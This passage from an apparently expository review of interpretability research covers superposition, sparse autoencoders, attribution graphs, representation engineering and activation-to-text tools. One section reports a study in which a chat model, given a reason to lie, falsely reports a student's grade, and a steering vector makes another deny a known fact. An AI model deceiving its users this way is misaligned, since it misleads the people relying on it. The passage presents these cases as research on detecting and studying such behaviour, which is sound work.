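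Their other arguments concerned learning. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions automatically generalizes this to gorillas. A new concept also needs only a new pattern, rather than a spare unit with the right connections, which may not exist. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that at least one unit is connected to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million.

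Whether a representation is distributed depends on whether one considers objects or their properties. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton asks whether we have a neuron for "big, yellow, Volkswagen". With 5 sizes, 10 colours and 50 makes, a unit for every combination would take 2,500 units, while a unit for every property would take 65. The second scheme represents each car with several units, but "yellow" still has its own unit. Someone could therefore accept most of the 1986 argument and still expect to find readable neurons by looking for properties instead of whole objects.

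Paul Smolensky drew a more radical conclusion in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He held that the concepts we have words for correspond to patterns over many units, that single units stand for something finer, and that only a description at the level of the units is exact. Explanations in terms of ordinary concepts would then be approximations, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. Researchers who work with learned features today agree with him that concepts are patterns, but they hope that a list of nameable patterns will be enough to explain the computation.

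### More concepts than dimensions

The modern version of the argument is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues built small networks in which they could watch this happen. Their basic model has to squeeze a list of concept strengths x into fewer numbers h and then recover it:

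h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that the network gives to one concept. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each of these directions, so every entry of WᵀW away from the diagonal measures how much two concepts overlap. The bias b shifts each result up or down. Training reduces the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

averaged over the data, where Iᵢ is the importance of concept i, or how much an error on it costs. Each concept is absent with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1.

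Without the ReLU, it never pays to store more concepts than there are dimensions, since the errors from overlap always outweigh the benefit. With the ReLU it can, and the case of two concepts in one dimension shows why. The network can keep one concept and output a constant guess for the other. Or it can give them opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Then ReLU(h) recovers the first concept and ReLU(−h) the second, perfectly, provided that only one is present. If both are, each comes out wrong by the strength of the weaker one. With equal importance, and with each concept present with probability p = 1 − S, the average losses are

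keep one concept: p/3 − p²/4

share the dimension: p²/3

Sharing gives a lower loss whenever p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.05 its loss is about 19 times smaller. If the second concept is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing gives a lower loss only when p is below 0.16, because storing the second concept can cause errors on the much more important first one.

The better solution changes where the two curves cross, so the network should switch abruptly between solutions instead of blending them. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance and found sharp boundaries between three outcomes: the network does not represent a concept, gives it its own dimension, or has it share a dimension with other concepts.

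### Five concepts in two dimensions

When five equally important concepts are each present 5% of the time and the network has two dimensions, it arranges their directions as a regular pentagon. Each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. If the directions have length 1 and only concept 1 is present, at full strength, the five dot products are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

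because cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values for free. A bias of −0.31 removes the false signals from the two neighbours, but it also reduces the correct answer to 0.69. The network can make up for this by lengthening the directions. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the answer is exactly right, but only as long as one concept is present:

| Concepts present at strength 1 | Dot products | Output after bias and ReLU |
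|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45, 0.45, −1.17, −1.17, 0.45 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.89, 1.89, −0.72, −2.34, −0.72 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.28, 0.89, 0.28, −0.72, −0.72 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both of the concepts that are present and reports one that isn't. But the concepts are so rare that two or more appear together in only 2.3% of inputs, so the network can represent five concepts in the space needed for two and seldom make such errors. The bias also weakens the output, so a concept at strength 0.5 comes back as 0.28. Trained networks end up with a slight negative bias, which leaves some interference.

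As with the 45-degree turn, the directions are meaningful but the individual coordinates are not, because at least four of the five concepts affect each coordinate however the pentagon is turned. Fitting in more concepts than dimensions is easier in higher-dimensional spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

The argument so far concerns spaces like the residual stream, whose coordinates aren't neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which gives it a privileged basis. One network had to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs with 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per input, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 inputs. When inputs were often present, each neuron handled one input. When inputs were rare enough, neurons handled several each, and the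 network still computed useful answers. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had one main input that accounted for nearly all of their strongest activations, and others that appeared only in weaker ones. Interpreting a neuron from its top 20 texts could therefore miss some of what it responds to.

The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, but it assumes much of what is disputed about large models: that the world consists of separate concepts, that there are more concepts than dimensions, and that each concept appears rarely. Elhage and colleagues chose the concepts themselves, so they knew the right answer. They expect superposition and mixed neurons to carry over to real networks, but they are much less sure about the geometry. The 2026 dispute is largely about the empirical question of whether neurons in large language models really are such mixtures.

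### Finding the directions

If superposition makes networks hard to read, one remedy is to train networks without it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this but abandoned the approach. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next word perfectly in that context but must split its probability among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. So training to predict the next word can favor a mixed neuron even without superposition. This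 supports the case for learned features, because a cleverer architecture may not get rid of mixed neurons.

They turned instead to the sparse autoencoder, which leaves the network as it is and looks for the directions afterwards. These are the equations in the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. For an activation vector x, each learned feature i has an activation

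fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is its encoder vector and cᵢ a bias. The autoencoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the features' directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets their relative weight. Neither term specifies which concepts the autoencoder should look for. The second term multiplies each activation by the length of its direction because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ huge.

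The number of features F is usually much larger than the number of neurons. If a layer with 512 neurons represents thousands of concepts, a dictionary with 512 entries can't include a separate direction for each. But a dictionary with more entries than neurons can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways, so a sparsity penalty is needed to select one. In the pentagon, for example, concept 2 lies exactly between concepts 1 and 3, so an activation produced by concept 2 alone equals both d₂ and 1.62 d₁ + 1.62 d₃. The first description has a penalty of 1 and the second 3.24, so training favours the first, which is correct.

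Bricken and colleagues deliberately avoided stronger algorithms for finding features, because a very powerful method might recover information from the activations that the network itself couldn't extract. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder does about as much computation as an MLP layer, so if it can extract a feature in one step, the network's next layer probably can too. This suggests that the network could use the learned features, though it doesn't show that it does.

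### From one layer to a production model

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 ReLU neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody could interpret. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders of several sizes on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 features.

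Their best example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding it at a high value made the model produce them. They then looked for an equivalent neuron. Among the 20 texts that most strongly activated each of the 512 neurons, they found one Arabic example in total. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone who examined this model one neuron at a time would have missed that it represents Arabic.

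Since they had picked this example for its clarity, they also ran a blind test on a broader sample. One researcher rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of each unit's activity to avoid being misled by the strongest activations. A score above 8 meant that a unit was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form even a hypothesis.

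This is a striking gap, even though the only rater was an author of the paper. Ignoring the neurons' negative poles can't explain it, because ReLU neurons don't have any. The model's small size is a better reason for caution. Training strongly favors sharing neurons among features when a model has only 512 of them to handle all the variety of internet text, and may favor it less when a model has hundreds of thousands.

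An autoencoder could find patterns in the text that have little to do with the model. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the model's weights and training an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Apart from features for single tokens, they could make little sense of what it found. They also trained a second copy of the model from a different random start. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other copy, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. This is one of the better arguments for features, given how few neurons Gurnee and colleagues could match between copies of GPT-2. It suggests that two networks can learn much the same concepts but divide them among their neurons differently.

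The researchers measured how much of the layer the features captured by replacing its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and a dictionary of 131,072 preserved 94.5%. These figures count every feature, including those nobody can interpret, so the share of the model that people understood was lower.

Dictionary size also changed which features appeared. With 512 entries, one feature covered base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 entries, three did. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text, a distinction they hadn't known to look for.

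Researchers did not yet know whether any of this would work on a large model. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Another advantage of learned features is that researchers can look for them in parts of a network that have no neurons, such as the residual stream.

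Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and in photographs, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not to the same typo in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other bugs. Raising its activation made the model report an error in correct code, and forcing it strongly negative made the model ignore a real bug. The researchers had labelled the features from the texts that activated them, so these effects on the model's output were an independent check on the labels.

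Most of the learned features do not appear to be simply rediscovered neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Automatic descriptions also predicted the activations of 100 random features significantly better than those of 100 random neurons.

But the dictionaries were far from complete. They left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest one never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features captured the model's own computation. Researchers have since documented other defects of sparse autoencoders, some serious.

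### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in a network, but not how it got there. To trace a computation with it, one still has to work out what the original MLP layers do between one set of features and the next. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP layer itself. It takes the layer's input x and tries to predict the layer's output from a few active features z:

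loss = ‖prediction − MLP(x)‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … )

Each feature then has an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and a decoder vector that writes to it, just as a neuron has an input and an output vector. The strength of the connection between two features is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. *DifFRACT* (2026) points out that this strength is the same for every input on paths that involve only MLP layers.

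Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach with the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. Networks often carry the same information through many layers, and separate transcoders would tend to learn a new feature for it at each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can replace this chain of near-copies with one feature, which *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives as the main reason for the design.

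Researchers can then swap the model's MLP layers for the transcoder to get a replacement model. In an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement chose the same next token as the original about 50% of the time. The prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues left out those on which the original was very confident. Still, a replacement that chooses a different token about half the time is not a reliable guide to the original.

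So they patch the replacement separately for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model, and add error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The patched version gives exactly the original's output. Once attention is fixed, the features affect each other in a simple way:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × connection from s to t

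The effects on a feature, including those from the input tokens and the error terms, add up to its total input. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the effects as arrows. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program prunes it. This typically removes nine-tenths of the points and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues say the same procedure gives useful results with ordinary neurons, but they found features clearer.

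### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. In their introductory example, the model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have got there in two steps, by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

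In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capital cities in general. This group and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a weaker shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

A graph describes the patched replacement, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model answered with something that wasn't a capital.

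Then they replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they turned off the Texas features and turned on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the two-step route, because an association between "Dallas" and "Austin" couldn't have produced that answer, but it isn't evidence that only learned features can reveal the route. *ADAG* (2026) notes that Arora and colleagues found very similar circuitry in a Llama model using neurons.

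A researcher might have guessed the Texas step in advance, but Lindsey and colleagues think the method is most valuable when it finds something nobody would have guessed. When the model wrote rhyming verse, after a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written the first word of the next line. The researchers had expected it to write one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

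### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Researchers writing on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, argue that imperfect "microscopes" like these are already good enough to answer many important questions. This seems right for the questions the method suits, but it has some large blind spots.

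The method's most important limitation is probably its treatment of attention. It fixes the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved between words but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature for text that follows "(b)", but not how the model identified option B, 1945, as correct, which was the interesting part.

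The error terms can hide just as much. They have arrows going out but none coming in, so researchers can't trace an influence back past them. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling, error terms made up almost everything at the scrambled words, and they couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To understand why the model made up an answer, we need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but a standard graph doesn't include them.

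Some features are narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger dictionaries made the features narrower still. Researchers grouped features by hand to make the boxes labelled "Texas" and "say a capital", and this grouping is part of why the explanation of the Dallas example looks simple.

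Finally, the transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers, but could do so by a different method from the model's. The patched replacement matches the original on the prompt it was built for, but the two may react differently when something changes. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by altering features and comparing the effects with the replacement's predictions. The predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers and much worse further on.

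## The case for explaining whole representations and behaviour

Some researchers prefer to describe a network's overall state or its behaviour without first splitting the network into thousands of parts. They think it is a mistake to expect small parts to explain the whole. People who study neurons and people who study learned features share this expectation, though they disagree about which parts to look at.

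### More is different

Supporters of this view usually cite *More Is Different* (1972), by the physicist Philip Anderson. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone could use those laws alone to work out how large systems behave. One of his examples was ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule that turns inside out tens of billions of times per second. Its stable states are therefore equal mixtures of the two orientations. A sugar molecule obeys the same laws but is too big to flip like this, so it stays left-handed or right-handed. Chemists need the concept of handedness to describe sugar, and they would probably not have arrived at it by thinking about ammonia.

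Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, apply Anderson's argument to neural networks. They conclude that researchers should choose units that suit the phenomenon and look for rules that hold at that level. This seems right, but we can't tell from the argument which level suits a language model. Explanations of a whole can also still refer to its parts, as when chemists who study sugar talk about atoms and bonds.

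### From single cells to populations

Barlow's neuron doctrine was most successful in the visual cortex. It had problems elsewhere, and *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes those in the motor cortex. The activity of cells there correlates with high-level properties of a movement, such as its path and speed, but also with low-level ones such as muscle force, and these correlations change over time. It is therefore hard to say what any one cell represents.

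Many neuroscientists now hold the population doctrine, which treats the joint activity of many neurons, rather than the single neuron, as the basic unit of computation. Saxena and Cunningham argued for it in 2019, and Ebitz and Hayden set it out for the study of cognition in 2021. Researchers represent the activity in a space with one axis per neuron, then study the shape of the path it traces and the region it stays in.

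An experiment on monkeys by Kaufman and colleagues (2014) shows what studying single cells can miss. The monkeys saw where they would have to reach, but had to wait for a signal before moving. While they waited, many cells in the motor cortex were already active, including cells that are also active during the reach. The researchers examined why this activity didn't move the arm.

Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons, each firing 10 times per second. If preparing to move raises one to 15 and lowers the other to 5, the sum is still 20. Kaufman and colleagues found that activity during the wait before movement changed mostly in combinations that cancel out like this. Nobody could discover this from one cell's tuning, because the cancellation depends on how the cells change together.

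*Ramping dynamics and theta oscillations reflect dissociable signatures during rule-guided human behavior* reports a related result in people. Activity in the prefrontal cortex settled into a smaller, more confined state when the situation was predictable, and the researchers could see this only by analysing their recording sites together. This is weaker evidence about what analysing single cells misses, because they compared sites rather than individual cells.

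Barack and Krakauer, in *Two views on the cognitive brain*, name the two styles of explanation after Charles Sherrington and John Hopfield. A Sherringtonian explanation traces signals through specific neurons and their connections. A Hopfieldian explanation describes movement within a space of representations, or transformations between such spaces, and treats the identity and wiring of particular neurons as secondary. Barack and Krakauer think the Sherringtonian view lacks the resources to explain cognition. The labels are a little unfair to Sherrington, who called the brain a "million-fold democracy". *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* places that phrase at the origin of population coding.

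Both styles of explanation apply to the monkeys' waiting period. A Hopfieldian would say that the activity moves only in directions that do not affect the muscles, and a Sherringtonian would use the connections that do the adding to explain why. Barack and Krakauer took part in a 2023 conference session called *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*.

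### A direction for honesty

Zou and colleagues propose a Hopfieldian programme for machine learning, which they call representation engineering. They first pick a concept, then look for the activity that goes with it across a whole layer. Honesty is their most detailed example.

They take a set of true statements and run each through a chat model twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The statement itself is the same both times, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. At each token of the statement they record the layer's activation vector h and compute

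d = h(honest) − h(dishonest).

Then they flip the sign of every other difference and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. They flip the signs because PCA normally subtracts the average first, which would remove the honesty component they want to find if it were the same in every difference. After flipping, that component is positive in half the differences and negative in the other half, so it becomes a large source of variation. The resulting direction v is the "reading vector", and the honesty score of a new activation h is the dot product v · h.

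On new examples, the score identified which instruction the model had received with more than 90% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a direction that only detected the word "dishonest" in the prompt might pass it too. So Zou and colleagues tried situations that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. In one, a student who has thrown out the teacher's gradebook must report a grade that was really a D-. When the model claimed a B+, a detector built from the scores responded strongly. But it also responded when the model wrote that it might be tempting to "say that I did better", so it seems to detect the topic of lying as well as lies.

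They also changed the activations. Adding the vector made the model answer honestly even after an instruction to lie, and subtracting it made it deny that the highest mountain is in the Himalayas. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, adding the vector raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model from 35.9% to 42.4%. A version that calculates a new difference for each input reached 54.0% but took more than three times as much computation.

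Zou and colleagues conclude that models often represent the truth internally but don't output it. They have good evidence that the direction influences how true the answers are. Their evidence that it shows what a model represents as true is weaker, because a direction that makes answers more careful could raise the same scores.

"Representation Engineering" gives advice on testing that is useful even to readers who disagree with its conclusion. Besides checking that a direction predicts a concept, it recommends strengthening or suppressing the direction, removing it to see whether performance drops, and restoring it to see whether performance recovers. In a comparison of methods for finding a direction for how desirable a situation is, the direction that predicted best had little or no effect on the model's behaviour.

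The honesty vector is one direction, just like the vector of a learned feature, so it is fair to question how "whole" this kind of explanation is. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, nevertheless describes the method as putting a global population of neurons at the centre of the analysis. The method differs from work on learned features in that Zou and colleagues start from a concept they care about and don't try to account for the rest of the activation.

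### Are language models too complex for mechanisms?

Hendrycks, who also worked on *Representation Engineering*, later wrote *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) with Hiscott. They argue that the search for mechanisms is unlikely to succeed, and begin by comparing neural networks with other complex systems. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Systems with huge numbers of weakly interacting parts have properties that the parts lack, so they think scientists do better to start with those properties.

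They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind can't capture everything an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, and a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model wouldn't have needed to be so large. What the paragraph leaves out will be mostly unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

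Another argument is the track record of research on individual components. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and these components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from more than a decade of such work as "roughly nonexistent". They add that models behave largely the same when researchers remove entire layers, which they take as a sign that single components reveal little.

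The argument from removing layers is the weakest of these. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so deleting one leaves the other contributions in place. A machine with some redundancy would also keep working after losing a part, even if every part were perfectly understandable. The compression argument is much better, but it also counts against top-down explanations. "This model tends to be honest" is a short description of a very large object, and it too leaves out the unusual cases.

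Researchers who study parts can reply that a short explanation of one answer can be right even if no short explanation of the whole model exists. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers say that their method reveals only part of what happens when Claude answers a prompt, but enough to provide solid evidence about, for example, concepts that it shares between languages. Their explanation of the Dallas prompt fits in a sentence, and it correctly predicted the answer when they swapped Texas for California. The comparison with weather also gives this side some support. Forecasting programs ignore molecules, but they divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate what passes between them, so meteorologists still work with a mechanism made of parts and have chosen a better size for those parts.

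This reply means giving up the original ambition of complete understanding. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written of building "the analogue of a highly precise and accurate MRI" for AI. Hendrycks and Hiscott responded that a real MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active and can't trace thoughts neuron by neuron. Seven months later, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards more directly useful problems.

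One could go further than Hendrycks and Hiscott and study only behaviour. Davies and Khakzar compare this to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained human behaviour by stimulus and response alone. Psychologists went back to studying mental processes because behaviourism couldn't account for language learning or working memory. Davies and Khakzar still expect behavioural explanation to work alongside the study of mechanisms, as it does in the study of people.

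### Weekdays in a circle

A more specific reason to look beyond single units is that some of a network's representations may have a geometric shape, which is hard to see by examining one direction at a time.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reducible features from irreducible ones. A feature that needs two numbers is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, the numbers are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or if it splits into alternatives that never occur together, like breeds of dog. Otherwise it is irreducible. A feature whose points are spread around a circle is irreducible, because knowing one coordinate always narrows down the other, however one turns the axes.

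To find such features, they grouped the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by how similar their directions were, then looked at the activity each group accounted for. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in a circle in calendar order. Two others did the same for the months and the years of the twentieth century. Among 1,000 groups, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on an automatic measure of irreducibility.

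Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced, 51.4 degrees apart, and we measure each day only along the direction that points to Monday:

| Day | Position along the Monday direction |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

This direction can't tell Tuesday from Sunday. A tilted one could separate all seven days, but along any single direction "two days later" is sometimes a step up and sometimes a step down. In two dimensions it is always the same rotation, by φ = 102.9 degrees:

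new x = x cos φ − y sin φ

new y = x sin φ + y cos φ

Each new coordinate depends on both old ones, so the natural unit for this calculation is the plane.

To check whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8, about what guessing would give, though it also has the circle. In the two larger models, the researchers then moved the activation at the day's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. The plane therefore carries information about which day it is, although this doesn't prove that the models calculate by rotating.

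They also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because "very early on" a day moved the activation slightly towards the day before. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found evidence against it. When they pushed an early layer's activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but moving it in a direction off the circle shifted the predicted hour by one to two hours. In almost 33,000 excerpts from the web, the activations gathered near the seven days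 and left the gaps between them empty.

The weekdays are therefore better described as seven separate states that lie in a circle. This partly supports explanations that list features, since a list could have one entry per day. But the list would leave out the order of the days, which someone needs to know to add two days to Monday. Engels and colleagues also found few other interpretable shapes and couldn't tell whether they had missed some or few exist.

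### The Jacobian lens

Some newer tools turn a layer's activation at one point in the text into words, without identifying what the layer is made of.

The simplest such tool is the logit lens. It takes the matrix that turns the final residual stream into next-token scores and applies it to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the model but badly near the beginning, where the layers store information in different directions than the final layer does.

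Anthropic's researchers introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They nudge the stream h at one layer and token position t and calculate how the final stream changes, at that position and at every later one t′. The table of these effects, one number for each pair of coordinates, is the Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 texts:

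J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Then they use this single matrix in place of all the remaining layers:

readout = softmax(W × norm(J h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model output, either immediately or later. The effect is averaged over texts because, in a single text, it would mix the concept with whatever else the model is doing there.

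In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither number was in the output. In another test, the model silently picked a sport, and swapping the vector for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" changed its answer to rugby.

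The researchers built the lens from effects on output, so its vectors would be expected to influence what the model says. They therefore split the model's representation of each concept into the part that a few lens vectors can express and the remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's counterpart brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

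The lens misses most of the model's state. Its words account for at most a tenth of the variance in any layer's activations, and the model can still write fluently when researchers suppress them. The lens can't express concepts that need more than one token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to token positions that distort the average. They sorted activations into clusters, fitted a separate Jacobian to each, and learned how much weight to give each cluster. This weighting mostly discards the bad clusters.

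### Turning activations into sentences

A list of words can't express a claim like "the user is probably a Russian speaker writing in English". Several groups have therefore trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. One kind of model, the activation oracle, learns by answering questions about activations. The researchers already know the answers from the text, so the training covers only things they know how to check.

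Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. They train two copies of the model together. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. The score is

share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

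A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The pair scores 0.3–0.4 after initial training on summaries of the preceding text, and 0.6–0.8 after further training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a description on the rhyme about the rabbit. At the end of the line "grab it", the description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt an activation from each version. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

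The descriptions sometimes contain false details. Given a text about a royal dynasty, for example, one might name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes and for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. The score measures only how well the second model can rebuild the activation from the descriptions, so they can score well without being true or even readable. Bricken and colleagues' earlier worry about very powerful methods also applies fully here, because a describer that is itself a large language model may infer things that the original model never worked out.

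Even so, Anthropic now puts much of its effort into tools like these. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to try to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, which has proved difficult. Translating activations into text is going well, though not yet well enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less than it used to. When a model misbehaves, Lindsey says, the investigation often depends on what it was "thinking" at the time or what in the context drove its decision. The team therefore now studies models' cognition at several levels of abstraction.

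## Does understanding require the representations the system itself uses?

If a description of a model's activations mentions a plan to end a line with "rabbit", a researcher can predict how the line will end without knowing which neurons or directions will produce it. Some people would call this understanding, but others think understanding begins only when the researcher has found the variables the network itself computes with. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about this in the case of brains long before language models existed, and interpretability researchers took most of their terms from that debate.

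### Feathers and flight

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate them with a cash register:

| Level | Question | Answer for a cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do, and why? | It adds prices |
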